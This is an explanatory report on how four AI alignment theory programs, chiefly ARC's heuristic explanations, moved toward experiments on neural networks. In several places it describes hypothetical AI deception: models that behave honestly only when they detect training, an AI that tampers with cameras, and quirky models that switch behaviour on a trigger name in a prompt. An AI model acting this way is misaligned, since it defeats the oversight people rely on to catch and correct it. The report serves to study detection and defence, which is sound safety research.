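# How Four AI Alignment Theory Programs Turned Toward Experiments on Neural Networks

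## The four research programs and three explanations for their change

AI alignment is research on making artificial intelligence systems do what people intend. Most alignment researchers work by experiment. They train a model, look for bad behavior and adjust the training. A smaller group has worked from theory, hoping that a general account of how learned systems work would justify trusting a system in untested situations. Four theory programs took shape between 2021 and 2023: heuristic explanations, shard theory, natural abstractions and developmental interpretability. By the end of 2024, researchers in all four had tried their ideas on trained neural networks. Some of the programs have since moved back toward theory. Their history is evidence about whether alignment theorists learned from experiments or gave up theory for them.

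### Neural networks and the alignment problem

A neural network is a large mathematical function made of simple steps. An input, such as a picture or a passage of text, enters as a list of numbers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the products, applies a simple nonlinear rule and passes the results to the next layer. The last layer produces an output, such as a label, a move in a game or a probability for each possible next word. The weights are among the network's parameters, which stay the same from one input to the next. The largest models have trillions of parameters. The intermediate numbers, called activations, differ for every input. Researchers can change the parameters, which affects every later run, or the activations, which affects only the current run.

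A training program sets the parameters, starting from random values. It runs the network on examples and computes a number called the loss, which is high when the outputs are far from the desired ones. It then calculates how a small change in each parameter would affect the loss, and moves all the parameters a small step in the direction that lowers it. In symbols, the parameters θ become θ − η∇L(θ), where L is the loss, ∇L is its slope with respect to each parameter, and η sets the size of the step. Developers repeat this process, called gradient descent, until the network does well. In reinforcement learning, the network receives a reward for its actions instead of matching a correct answer, but the principle is the same.

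Training produces a working neural network but no description of how it works. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano (2026) gives a simple example. Anyone can measure how often GPT-5.6 solves randomly generated math problems, but nobody can predict that rate by analyzing the computations inside the model.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), the nonprofit behind heuristic explanations, describes the aim of alignment as training models to be helpful and honest, when powerful models might otherwise try to manipulate and deceive people. This is difficult because the loss depends only on what a network does during training. A network that always tells the truth has the same loss as one that tells the truth only when it detects that it is in training, so gradient descent does not push the second toward the first. Penalizing bad behavior has the same weakness, because it could train a model either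 to avoid the behavior or to avoid getting caught. Christiano thinks evidence from the last few years has made the second outcome look more likely.

More testing helps only up to a point. If a failure occurs on one input in a million, a tester who draws a thousand inputs at random has about a one-in-a-thousand chance of seeing it. After release, the system may also receive inputs unlike any in the test.

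It is unclear how serious this is. Christiano estimates a 20 to 30 percent chance that existing methods of alignment and control will break down before AI is broadly superhuman. One reader objected that the methods already fail, since current models do not reliably do what people intend. Christiano replied that "break down" meant only that developers could no longer get competitive work out of a system without it taking over. His estimate implies that existing methods are probably sufficient in principle, but he adds that developers may still apply them too poorly to prevent a takeover.

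### What each program promised

Paul Christiano founded ARC in 2021. A visitor's account, *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025), describes its reputation for being unusually theoretical and abstract. ARC's first report was about how to get a model to reveal what it knows when people cannot check the answer. In 2022 its researchers took up heuristic explanations, formal arguments weaker than proofs that show why a computation produces its result. They wanted a method that would work in the worst case, so they rejected any algorithm once they could tell a plausible story about how it would eventually fail. This rule let them discard most ideas without building anything, so they had little early use for experiments. ARC acknowledges that the rule can also exclude methods that would succeed because of some helpful structure in realistic networks.

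Alex Turner and Quintin Pope developed shard theory in 2022. Turner had spent years proving theorems about agents that maximize reward, and had come to think that the theorems wrongly treated reward as the goal an agent ends up with. Shard theory replaces the single goal with many learned circuits, called shards, each of which pushes decisions toward some outcome in the situations that activate it. For example, people tend to care more about a friend who is in the room. The theory was meant to explain how training produces values. It also suggested a more forgiving target for alignment, since an AI would not need a perfect objective as long as concern for human welfare weighed heavily enough in its decisions. Turner and Pope presented the theory informally, and Turner later wished they had stated its claims as propositions and called it a "frame".

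John Wentworth, later joined by David Lorell, began the natural abstractions program in 2021. Its hypothesis, which LessWrong's *Natural Abstraction* quotes from the first project post, has two parts. First, for most systems, a short summary holds all the information that is relevant far away, as temperature, volume and particle number do for a gas. Second, many different kinds of mind will learn roughly the same summaries. If both are true, a human concept should have a counterpart inside an AI. In *The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025), Wentworth and Lorell say they would use this correspondence to look for a good target among the AI's internal concepts, then redirect the system's own search toward that target.

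Developmental interpretability is the program of Timaeus, an organization launched in October 2023. Its research director was the mathematician Daniel Murfet, and its executive director was Jesse Hoogland, who trained in theoretical physics. The program draws on singular learning theory (SLT), Sumio Watanabe's theory of Bayesian learning in models where many parameter settings give the same behavior. The founders proposed that structure forms inside a network at phase transitions, points in training where the network's internal structure changes sharply. Tools that detect these transitions might let developers prevent dangerous capabilities or values from forming. Timaeus planned from the start to run machine learning experiments alongside the mathematics, so it fits the idea of a turn from theory to experiment less well than the other three programs do. The founders also published the best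 objection they knew of, that nobody could yet say how common such transitions are or whether they are a good target for alignment.

| Program | First statement | First experiment on a trained network | Latest stated direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heuristic explanations | 2021: ARC's first report; 2022: first paper on heuristic explanations | 2024: a draft, then in October a study of rare outputs of small language models | 2026: find mechanistic explanations of network behavior and use them to detect and correct misalignment |
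| Shard theory | 2022: Turner and Pope's essays | Early 2023: a maze-solving network | 2024: Turner hopes to supervise a formal version; 2025: work on training methods |
| Natural abstractions | 2021: first project post | By 2022: a small network trained on handwritten digits | End of 2025: look for the next theoretical "foothold" |
| Developmental interpretability | 2023: agenda and founding of Timaeus | 2023: a toy network that stores many features in few dimensions | 2026: merger into Resolution, which combines theory with experiments |

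The last column shows that the programs did not move steadily toward experiments. In 2025 ARC reorganized its work around a more concrete goal, which its *Competing with sampling* describes as outperforming random sampling at understanding a network's outputs. Much of the progress since then concerns networks with random parameters. Wentworth and Lorell are again mostly looking for mathematics. In 2026, researchers from Timaeus and from the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team founded Resolution, originally named Sequent. It cites the lack of any large alignment organization focused on theory as one reason for its existence.

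Turner's most recent move has a separate cause. Turner left Google DeepMind over a military contract, according to both Turner's *Why I Left Google DeepMind* (2026) and the OECD's *Google DeepMind Researcher Resigns Over Unrestricted Pentagon AI Deal* (2026). The resignation is not evidence for or against shard theory.

### What an experiment can do for a theory

A program's experiments can serve its theory in different ways. The most demanding is to test a claim that could fail, which requires the theory to rule out some result in advance. For example, ARC's matching sampling principle is the conjecture that, given a suitable explanation, an estimate deduced from a network's structure can be as accurate as random sampling for the same amount of computation. Researchers can try to build such an estimator and compare its accuracy with that of sampling. A failure would be hard to interpret,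 because a suitable estimator may exist that the researchers haven't found. Christiano nonetheless calls ARC's current bet falsifiable, and thinks that if it is going to fail, there is a significant probability of finding out within six to twelve months.

Other experiments check whether a measurement method is accurate. In SLT, the local learning coefficient measures the effective complexity of a trained network near its current parameters. Researchers can only estimate it in practice, but they can test the estimator on a small system where they know the correct value by other means. Agreement between the two values is a reason to trust the estimator on larger networks, though it doesn't show whether the coefficient is relevant to safety.

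Some experiments aim to show that something exists, and one good case is enough for that. Turner and colleagues expected a maze-solving network to have several context-dependent goals, and they found them. Such a result doesn't show how common the thing is, and it depends on a clear definition. When Timaeus announced itself, a reader pointed out that S-shaped loss curves are common in ordinary networks, but that they aren't enough to establish a phase transition in the physicist's sense, which is a stronger claim.

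An experiment may also yield a spin-off method, a useful technique found while pursuing a theory. Turner's work on the maze network led to steering vectors, directions that a researcher adds to a network's activations to change its behavior. They work whether or not shards are the right way to describe a network. A defender of shard theory can reply that a theory deserves some credit if it keeps leading people to useful methods. That seems fair if the theory pointed to the method beforehand, but the method is weak evidence for the theory if many other lines of thought would have led to the same method.

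Some experiments reveal little about the theory behind them. In late 2023 and early 2024, Wentworth and Lorell spent three to four months trying to build an image editor based on their theory, choosing the easiest and hackiest option at each step. *The Plan − 2024 Update* (2024) reports that the editor did not work very well and, worse, that they got little useful feedback from the failure. Because the design had so many shortcuts, a bad result was only weak evidence against the theory.

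### Three explanations and what they predict

One explanation is that the programs changed because their researchers learned from evidence. If so, their claims should have changed after particular results and in the direction those results supported. Researchers should be able to name the finding that changed their minds, and the claims they dropped should be the ones that did badly when tested. A return to theory would also fit if an experiment had exposed a gap that only theory could fill. A program that ran experiments for years without changing its central claims would be hard to explain this way.

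A second explanation is that the programs changed under pressure from funders and from timelines, meaning researchers' estimates of how soon AI that could escape human control will arrive. If so, we would expect the dates of change to follow new AI models, grants and job offers more closely than a program's own results. We would also expect researchers to cite urgency and prefer work that produces results soon. Turner did give the speed of AI progress as a reason for moving to empirical work at the end of 2022.

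But short timelines do not lead everyone to experiments. Wentworth and Lorell plan to keep working on foundations until very late even if time is short, because they expect human understanding to remain the bottleneck. Resolution's founders think superintelligence may be only a few years away and want more theory, with AI systems doing much of the research. So short timelines explain the change only if the researchers who made it also doubted their theory could be ready in time.

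The effect of funders should be easier to date. If money drove a change, the money or the prospect of it should have come first, and the funder should have wanted the new kind of work. Good Ventures' *Timaeus* (2025) records two grants in January 2025, totaling $1,557,000 and recommended by the funder Open Philanthropy, for work that might lead to "valuable applications in AI alignment". Timaeus had been running experiments for more than a year by then, so the grants could have enlarged the experimental work but not started it.

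The remaining explanation is retreat from foundational aims, the things a program first said it would deliver if its theory succeeded. If this explanation is right, the goals shrank although no result had shown the old ones to be out of reach. People would have stopped working on the theory's central questions while those were still open, and the newer work would make sense to someone who had never heard of the theory. A smaller goal is not enough to show retreat, since lowering an aim can be the right response to what one has learned. It is a retreat only if no result came between the old goal and the new one. Not every program has lowered its aims. Resolution says it is not trying to prove safety guarantees for neural networks, whereas Christiano keeps ARC's most ambitious goals and gives them about a 10 percent chance.

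More than one explanation can be true of the same program, or even of the same decision. A researcher who expects powerful AI soon might drop a foundational aim for lack of time, turn to experiments, and then learn something from them that changes the theory. Turner's reasons for the move in 2022 included the pace of AI, weariness with online argument, and a colleague's advice that such argument achieved little. Turner wrote these reasons down in 2024, nearly two years later, and such recollections are best checked against the dates of papers, grants and job changes.

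This report compares these four programs because they changed, so its findings cannot show how often theory programs change. Measuring that would require also counting programs that stayed with theory, closed, or never published much. These missing cases matter most for the explanation from timelines. Every alignment researcher saw the same rapid progress in AI after 2022, so the natural comparison would be a program that faced the same pressure but stayed with theory.

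## Heuristic explanations up to 2024: from formal arguments to rare outputs of language models

ARC's research on explanations grew out of a problem it posed in 2021. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano (2021) imagined an AI that predicts what cameras will show after a series of actions. People choose the actions whose predicted pictures look best, but some actions tamper with the cameras so that the pictures look good whatever happens in the room. The AI may well represent the tampering internally, because doing so helps it predict the pictures. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) means training the AI to report such facts even when people cannot see them.

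Rewarding correct answers on questions that people can check does not solve this, because a model can earn the reward either by reporting what it has worked out or by predicting what a human would conclude from the pictures. These two strategies give different answers only when the pictures fool people, and in those cases nobody can supply the right answer for training. ARC described the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. It asked outsiders for ideas, evaluated 30 proposals from 25 people, and awarded $70,000 to eight of them.

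By November 2022 ARC had settled on a different approach, which its *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* illustrates with a diamond in a vault watched by cameras. Researchers collect cases where the diamond certainly stayed in place, and find out why the AI's computation predicts a picture of a diamond in those cases. In a new case, they check whether the same reason applies, so they don't have to guess beforehand how a thief might cheat. The normal reason might be that light keeps reflecting off a stable arrangement of atoms. If a thief swaps the diamond for a perfect-looking fake between two video frames, the picture stays the same but that reason no longer holds.

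The plan needs an explanation based on the network's weights. "The AI was trained to match reality" is true of every case, so it can't distinguish the honest cases from the others. Nobody expects to prove that a huge learned simulation keeps objects where they are, so ARC turned to heuristic explanations instead of proofs.

### Independent until shown otherwise

*Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) started from a habit of mathematicians. When they know of no link between X and Y, they estimate the average of the product XY by multiplying the two averages, E[XY] ≈ E[X]E[Y]. If someone later finds a link, they revise the estimate.

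Their main example is twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by two, such as 11 and 13. A random number up to N is prime with probability of about 1/ln N. If whether x is prime were independent of whether x + 2 is prime, both would be prime with probability of about 1/ln²N, which gives about N/ln²N pairs. But when x is an odd prime, x + 2 is also odd, which makes it more likely to be prime. All the known corrections together raise the estimate by about 30 percent. The same reasoning fails completely for x and x + 1, because one of them is always even. So people can be very confident in a heuristic estimate and still have to abandon it when someone notices a connection it ignored.

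Christiano and colleagues proposed studying this on Boolean circuits, networks of simple gates that pass ones and zeros. Take three inputs a, b and c, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. One gate outputs 1 when a and b are both 1, and another outputs 1 when b and c are both 1. The circuit outputs 1 when exactly one of these gates does. Each gate is on with probability 1/4, so if they were independent the circuit would output 1 with probability

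¼ × ¾ + ¾ × ¼ = 3/8.

But the gates share the input b. Both are on whenever a, b and c are all 1, which has probability 1/8, twice the 1/16 that independence implies. With this correction the answer is

¼ + ¼ − 2 × 1/8 = 1/4,

and listing the eight possible inputs confirms it. The paper's own circuit is slightly larger and has the same flaw: the first estimate is 30/64 and the true value is 2/8.

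Nobody can list the inputs of a circuit with millions of gates. An argument would instead serve as advice about which correlations to track. Christiano and colleagues call a program that takes such arguments and returns a best guess a heuristic estimator, by analogy with a proof checker. They built one, but the probabilities it returned were often below 0 or above 1. They also listed six properties that a good estimator should have, but knew of no estimator with all six. For example, its guess for a sum should equal the sum of its guesses for the parts, and its guesses should be consistent with proofs and unaffected by repeated or irrelevant arguments.

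ARC did not require every valid argument to improve the estimate. Suppose three unknown numbers are each +1 or −1, so the default guess for their sum is 0. A proof that the first number is +1 raises the guess to 1. If the other two are −1, the sum is −1, and the proof has increased the error from 1 to 2. Someone could exploit this by picking arguments to mislead. ARC lists cherry-picking among its open problems because the search for an explanation must not bias the resulting estimate.

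A search also needs a way to score explanations. In 2024, ARC proposed surprise accounting, which adds the length of an explanation to the surprise that remains after accepting it. Suppose the default estimate gives a behavior a probability of 1/1,024, which is 10 bits of surprise, the same as ten coin flips all landing heads. An argument that takes 4 bits to state and raises the probability to 1/2 leaves 1 bit of surprise, so the total falls from 10 to 5. Restating the behavior would take about 10 bits, so the total would not fall. The scheme is still informal, and ARC says many details are missing.

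For the method to work in the worst case, every surprising behavior of a network must have some structural reason behind it. ARC calls this assumption the no-coincidence principle.

### Two uses for an explanation

The vault plan became known as mechanistic anomaly detection. Let f(x) be a property of the model's output on input x, such as whether it predicts a safe diamond. An explanation accounts for how f varies around its average E[f] on a trusted set of inputs. Given a new input x*, the detector measures how much of the difference f(x*) − E[f] the same explanation accounts for. The detector looks for anomalies in how the model processes the input, so the input itself may look ordinary. ARC hoped this would also expose a model that behaves well only to survive training, since its good behavior in training and its later bad behavior would have different causes.

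In 2022 ARC already thought there was a good chance that finding the explanations would be impossible. It also had no mathematical definition of a "mechanistic anomaly". Filan (2023), introducing an interview with ARC's Mark Xu, described the hope that a formal account of heuristic reasoning would make one possible. Three years later a researcher at ARC wrote that nobody had turned the idea into a precise conjecture, and that it had mostly been set aside for the time being.

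The other use, low probability estimation, was easier to state. The task is to estimate how likely a model is to produce a precisely defined bad output on inputs from a precisely defined source. Even a tiny probability matters when a system handles vast numbers of inputs or an attacker searches for the rare ones that cause the bad output. With a good estimator, developers could also train the model to lower the estimated probability without having seen a failure.

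### The rare-outputs experiment

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tried this on three small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. The networks had one, two and four layers and were trained on web text and computer code. Each chooses the next token, a word or piece of a word, from a vocabulary of 48,262. Wu and Hilton always took the top-scoring token, so only the input was random. They asked how often a given token would score highest.

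They defined eight sources of inputs, each 21 to 34 tokens long:

- strings of hexadecimal characters
- capitalized words from Python code
- Python tokens ending in a colon
- Python tokens starting with "if"
- someone screaming in capital letters
- English words
- Spanish words
- a fill-in pattern of the form "A for American R for Return"

Every source draws its tokens independently, so the inputs are jumbled tokens rather than sentences. For each model and source, Wu and Hilton ran about 4.3 billion random inputs (2³²) to find the true output frequencies. They picked up to 256 target tokens with true probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They limited the estimation methods to roughly 65,536 runs (2¹⁶) per target, too few for plain random sampling to produce most targets even once.

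Two of the methods used importance sampling. They draw inputs from an altered source that makes the target more common, then correct for the change. Each hit has weight p(x)/q(x), where p is the input's original probability and q the altered one, so a hit on an input made 1,000 times as likely counts for 1/1,000. The simpler version, independent token gradient importance sampling (ITGIS), adjusts each position in the input separately. Metropolis–Hastings importance sampling (MHIS) moves from one whole input to another, changing one token at a time, so it can use combinations of tokens that matter together. Both methods must find inputs that trigger the target.

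The other two methods used activation extrapolation, which needs no such inputs. Quadratic logit decomposition (QLD) came directly from the presumption of independence. It records the network's final activations on 65,536 random inputs and splits each into two parts, one along a direction important for the target and the other containing the remainder. It treats the parts as independent, so it can pair any first part with any second part. This gives 65,536², or about 4.3 billion, synthetic activations, and the estimate is the share of them that would produce the target. Gaussian logit difference (GLD), a simple baseline, fits a bell curve to the gap between the target's score and the top score.

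Wu and Hilton scored each estimate q against the true probability p with the Itakura–Saito loss, p/q − ln(p/q) − 1. A perfect estimate scores 0. An estimate ten times too high scores about 1.4 and one ten times too low about 6.7, so the loss penalizes missing a danger more than raising a false alarm. An estimate of zero would score infinity. To avoid this, they adjusted each method's outputs with a curve fitted using the known probabilities of other tokens. The table gives the average loss over the eight sources, with the best constant guess in place of plain sampling.

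| Model | Constant guess | GLD | QLD | ITGIS | MHIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | 2.49 | 2.36 | 1.70 | 1.37 | 1.55 |
| 2 layers | 2.59 | 2.50 | 2.09 | 1.70 | 1.65 |
| 4 layers | 2.62 | 2.48 | 2.16 | 1.92 | 1.48 |

QLD beat both importance sampling methods in only one of the 24 combinations of model and source, Spanish words in the one-layer model. On the fill-in pattern in the four-layer model, it scored 2.39, against 0.55 for MHIS. The comparison favored importance sampling in one respect, because it needs new runs for every target, whereas QLD reuses the same 65,536 for all of them. But when Wu and Hilton gave QLD many more samples, it improved and then leveled off, still behind the sampling methods. They concluded that the independence assumption was at fault. QLD's estimates were like the first guess of 3/8 in the circuit example, with no further argument to correct them.

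This was a limited setback for the theory. ARC had never predicted that a single uncorrected presumption would beat a search for examples, so the result refuted none of its claims. But it did show how little the idea could deliver before anyone knew how to find the corrections. Wu and Hilton remained interested in activation extrapolation for two reasons. First, lowering an importance sampling estimate amounts to training on the failures that the search found, which developers already do. Second, the search sometimes has no realistic chance of finding an example. If a model computed SHA-256, a standard scrambling function, nobody could find an input that gives a chosen output, but treating the output as random immediately gives its probability. Real networks may contain behavior this hard to trigger, but the experiment wasn't designed to test that.

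In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) retested the methods on the same models and sources. They objected to the fitted curve because in practice nobody would know the true probabilities needed to fit it. Without the curve, importance sampling often returned exactly zero for the rarest tokens. QLD avoided zeros, but its estimates were too high, most of all for the rarest events. Some of importance sampling's lead in 2024 may therefore have come from the fit.

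Parulekar and Liu also built a new method that works on activations and reaches a rare event through a chain of less rare ones, much as nine successive one-in-ten steps have a combined probability of one in a billion. When the loss penalized over- and underestimates about equally, the new method beat all the older ones on the one- and four-layer models and tied with QLD on the two-layer model. When the loss penalized underestimates much more, QLD did better than the new method because its tendency to overestimate became an advantage. These results support the idea that activations hold useful information about rare outputs. They support heuristic explanations less strongly, because the new method still samples, from a distribution fitted to activations, and doesn't explain why the output is rare.

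### Outside tests of anomaly detection

ARC had invited other groups to test mechanistic anomaly detection without waiting for its theory. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), of the research group EleutherAI, trained the language models Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B to answer questions in two ways, depending on a name in the prompt. The models were supposed to answer correctly if the name came from an "Alice-like" group and follow a faulty rule if it came from a "Bob-like" group. The anomaly detectors learned what was normal from easy Alice questions alone, then had to flag the Bob cases among hard questions with new names.

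In an earlier version, every normal prompt contained the name "Alice", so a detector could succeed by checking for it. Using many names instead made the task as hard or harder on every dataset except modular addition.

The researchers measured success by the chance that a detector ranks a random Bob case as more suspicious than a random Alice case, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On arithmetic, the average over detectors was between 0.86 and 0.97 for both models, and the best detectors were nearly perfect. Results on other subjects varied widely. For questions about city populations, the average was 0.91 on Mistral and 0.49 on Llama. Llama had failed to learn the two behaviors on some subjects, so there was nothing to detect there. But it had learned them for populations and judging sentiment, and detection was still poor on both. Johnston and colleagues concluded that such detectors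 might be useful where the stakes are low, but that high-stakes use would need better detectors and better tests.

Most of these detectors measured how far a model's activations were from the normal range, and they tended to agree on which cases were easy. None of them used a heuristic explanation, so the mixed results show that simple statistics are an unreliable substitute for one, but leave open whether ARC's explanations would do better. Detectors that estimated how parts of the network affected the answer were somewhat closer to ARC's idea. They did worse overall than the activation-based detectors, but sometimes beat chance where those did not.

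### Matolcsi's objections and ARC's reply

David Matolcsi worked on ARC's theory from October 2023 to January 2025 and left after losing confidence in the plan. Matolcsi explained why in a series of posts, *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025). The deeper objections were about neural networks, but Matolcsi doubted the no-coincidence principle even in mathematics. Mathematicians overwhelmingly believe the Hadamard conjecture, a simple statement about grids of +1s and −1s, but ARC's researchers had found no simple argument for it.

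Given the word "Barack", the language model GPT-2 continues with "Obama". Nothing inside the network explains why, since the weights only record a fact about the training text. An explanation has to accept such facts, which Matolcsi calls empirical regularities, as given. But an explanation that accepts too many becomes useless. For example, "the model behaves well when asked to" is also a regularity that researchers observe, but a deceptive model would produce it too.

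This leads to the problem of capacity allocation, which is deciding what an explanation of limited length should cover. Suppose a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but not that gravity causes both. An explanation that connected the two would be better by most standards. But a search that rewarded such connections could use up its capacity rediscovering physics that the model never learned, and never reach the part of the network where deception might be found. ARC considered working backward from a catastrophe detector, for example a weaker but trusted model that studies each proposed action at great length. Matolcsi knew of no worked-out way to trace the detector's verdicts back to the relevant parts of the network.

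Explaining events by what agents want raises a similar difficulty. People explain full supermarket shelves by saying that competent employees want to fill them, and there is hardly any other brief way to explain a world full of agents. But "a competent AI wants the cameras to show a diamond" applies equally to an AI that honestly guards the diamond and to one that tampers with the cameras.

According to Matolcsi, by early 2025 ARC had set aside the general formal language for heuristic arguments to work on problems closer to neural networks. Much of that work concerned small networks trained on exact tasks, such as finding the second-largest number in a list. Everything about such a network is in principle explainable, so ARC could postpone the problem of explaining empirical regularities. In Matolcsi's account, an obstacle within the theory pushed ARC toward experiments on trained networks,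 and Matolcsi does not mention a grant or a new AI model. This is one former employee's recollection, but Matolcsi was critical of the plan and had little reason to flatter it.

In 2025, an ARC researcher answered that a formal framework that convincingly applied to neural networks would probably be useful for something, even if the planned applications changed. After more discussion, the researcher agreed that any realistic use in alignment would have to rely on empirical regularities.

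ARC replied more fully in the comments in 2026, after its work on the matching sampling principle had changed the plan. It now wants to explain everything that is purely a matter of computation, and to accept facts without explanation only when they concern outside data. For example, it would accept the simple fact that "Obama" follows "Barack". A method that prefers simple facts would not accept that a particular model always behaves well, because that fact is about as complicated as the model itself. ARC now also wants an explanation for the value of a queen in chess, which it had earlier been willing to accept without one.

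The reply also drops the old form of capacity allocation. ARC now imagines a series of estimators with different computation limits. A network with a trillion parameters would get a single explanation of roughly the same size, covering the structure the network learned. The explanation would not need to include unimportant details, because the estimator could work them out when it had more computing time. Part of the allocation problem remains, since ARC must still decide which facts about the outside data to model. An AI that builds another AI would also face its own alignment problem, which ARC does not promise to solve.

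This answers Matolcsi's question about priorities by making the plan more ambitious, as the reply acknowledges. It also makes failure easier to recognize, because if the method cannot explain networks that do purely computational tasks, ARC will not be able to attribute the failure to empirical regularities.

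## Heuristic explanations since 2025: estimating network outputs without sampling

By early 2025 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) had several ways to estimate a quantity from the structure of a computation, but no standard for deciding when an estimate was good enough. *Competing with sampling* set one. An estimate deduced from a network's structure, which ARC now calls a mechanistic estimate, should be as accurate as random sampling that uses the same amount of computation. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* had described a visitor's struggle to think of experiments on current models that would bear on ARC's original problem of eliciting latent knowledge. Experiments for the new goal are easy to design, because random sampling works on any network that researchers can run.

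Estimating outputs without sampling could also help developers train a model to avoid rare catastrophes. Suppose they have a detector that returns 1 for a catastrophic output and 0 otherwise. They search for a source of inputs that makes catastrophes as common as possible, while training the model to make them rare. Both steps require estimating the probability of a catastrophe, even when it is too rare to appear in a sample. The detector might also miss catastrophic outputs from a clever model, which ARC hopes to prevent separately through mechanistic anomaly detection.

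ARC gives a simple example of how structure helps. Suppose the detector returns 1 only when three conditions hold at once, each with a probability of one in a million. If an analysis of the networks shows that the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is

10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸.

Sampling until a whole catastrophe occurred would take about 10¹⁸ samples, but someone who knew the structure could estimate the three probabilities separately with about 3 million samples in total.

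Real networks have much more complicated structure, and ARC doesn't expect people to understand it. An explanation could be as large as the network and just as unreadable, as long as an algorithm can use it to produce an estimate. Most other researchers who study the insides of networks want a partial explanation that a person can follow.

### The matching sampling principle

A sampler who averages N random runs has an expected squared error equal to the variance of the output divided by N. Reaching a squared error of ε² times the variance therefore takes 1/ε² runs. ARC's matching sampling principle is the conjecture that a mechanistic estimator can do as well. For every network architecture there should be an estimator, and for every setting of the parameters θ an explanation π no longer than a constant multiple of θ, such that for every tolerance ε:

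- the estimator takes at most a constant multiple of 1/ε² times as long as one run of the network
- its squared error is at most ε² times the variance of the output
- it is mechanistic

For example, if ε = 0.01, the estimator may take about as long as 10,000 runs, and its squared error must be at most one ten-thousandth of the variance.

ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic". Michael Winer, a researcher at ARC, describes it as never assuming that unseen behavior resembles observed behavior. Suppose a network takes 20-bit inputs, a rough argument suggests that its average output is 0, and 100 test inputs all give 1. A sampler would estimate the average as 1. A mechanistic estimator with no better argument would still assume an average of 0 for the untested inputs, so its estimate would be 100 out of 1,048,576, or about 0.0001. If the network does always output 1, there should be a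 structural reason, and the estimator needs an explanation that includes it. This caution makes sense for a model that may behave well only when someone is testing it, though it would be unreasonable in an opinion poll.

The argument for the principle is that any departure from a sensible first guess either has a reason or can be checked with little computation. Suppose a simple argument predicts that a circuit with 100 input bits outputs 1 on 50 percent of inputs, but the true figure is 49 percent. Sampling would reveal the difference after about 10,000 runs. Perhaps some gates share inputs, in which case the explanation can include the correlations. Or perhaps only the first ten bits matter, and 49 percent of their 1,024 patterns happen to give 1. That number has no reason behind it, but an estimator that is given the relevant bits can check all 1,024 patterns.

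If it had time for only 512 of them, it would do only somewhat better than sampling. ARC therefore asks its estimators only to match sampling in general. It expects a method that never does worse than sampling to do much better than sampling on trained networks, because they have so much structure to exploit.

The first version of the principle had a loophole, which was that the explanation could simply contain the answer. ARC closed it by giving the network a second input, a context c chosen at random after the explanation is fixed. Writing M for the network's output, G for the estimate and E for an average, the requirement becomes

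E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² × E_c[Var_x M(c, x)].

A short explanation can't include the answer for every possible context, so it has to contain something that helps with most of them. ARC doesn't require accuracy in every context, because a context c could itself be a complicated program whose structure an explanation written beforehand couldn't cover.

An explanation is useful for safety only if someone can find it. ARC therefore has a "train and explain" version of the principle, which says that every training procedure should have a matching explaining procedure that takes about as long, uses the same random choices, and builds the explanation while training builds the network. If explaining took exactly as long as training, the total computation would double, which ARC considers a small sacrifice for avoiding a catastrophe.

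Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) point out in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* that if these bold conjectures are true, researchers could predict how often one chess program beats another by reasoning about the rules and each program's strengths, without having them play. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano thinks good explanations very likely exist, but he puts the chance that finding them is not much harder than finding the behavior they explain below 50%.

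### Cumulant propagation

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) began with networks whose parameters are random, as they are before training. Its first success was in estimating what share of all directions lie within 90 degrees of every one of several random directions. This is equivalent to estimating how often a one-layer random network outputs all zeros. ARC's algorithm takes the random directions one at a time, and after each step replaces its exact result with the best simple polynomial approximation. ARC later generalized the approach to other averages of random products.

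Wilson Wu (not the Wu of the rare-outputs experiment) and colleagues then studied multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), networks in which every neuron in one layer feeds every neuron in the next. The networks have L hidden layers between input and output, each with n neurons (the width). The nonlinear rule is usually ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The weights are drawn independently from a bell curve with variance 2/n, and the inputs also follow bell curves. The task is to estimate one particular network's average output over all inputs, given its weights.

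Their method, cumulant propagation, comes from ARC's 2022 paper on the presumption of independence. Cumulants are numbers that summarize a probability distribution. The first-order cumulants are the means. The second-order ones are the variances and covariances, and the third-order ones measure lopsidedness and three-way relationships. For two activations X and Y,

E[XY] = E[X]E[Y] + Cov(X, Y),

so tracking the covariance corrects a presumption of independence. All cumulants from the third order upward are zero for a bell curve, so they measure how far a distribution departs from one.

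The algorithm works as follows:

1. Choose the highest order K to track, and write down the cumulants of the inputs. Each input has mean 0 and variance 1, and all the other cumulants are 0.
2. Multiply by the layer's weights W. The means m become Wm and the covariance matrix C becomes WCWᵀ, with similar formulas for higher orders.
3. Apply the nonlinear rule. The algorithm approximates the rule with a polynomial that fits best where a bell curve has most of its probability, then calculates the new cumulants up to order K and drops the smaller terms.
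4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for each hidden layer, multiply by the final weights, and return the means.

No input ever passes through the network.

A small example shows where the errors come from. Suppose two neurons receive independent inputs from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. After ReLU, each output averages about 0.40. A neuron in the next layer adds the first output and subtracts half of the second, so its input has a mean of 0.20 and a variance of about 0.43. If we assume that this input also follows a bell curve, we estimate its average after ReLU as 0.37. The true value is 0.32, because ReLU outputs are zero half the time and lopsided otherwise. Including the input's third cumulant lowers the estimate to 0.36. With only two neurons, the corrections shrink slowly. In a wide layer, each neuron adds up hundreds of outputs, so the sum is much closer to a bell curve and a few corrections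 are enough.

Others had already propagated means and covariances through networks. Wu and colleagues extended this to any order and worked out which terms they could safely drop. The covariance between two different neurons is typically around 1/√n, so its higher powers quickly become negligible. But a neuron's variance doesn't shrink with width, so the algorithm needs a more careful calculation for quantities that involve the same neuron more than once. When K is odd, it also tracks one summary number from the next order. Without these two adjustments, the error stopped falling as the networks got wider.

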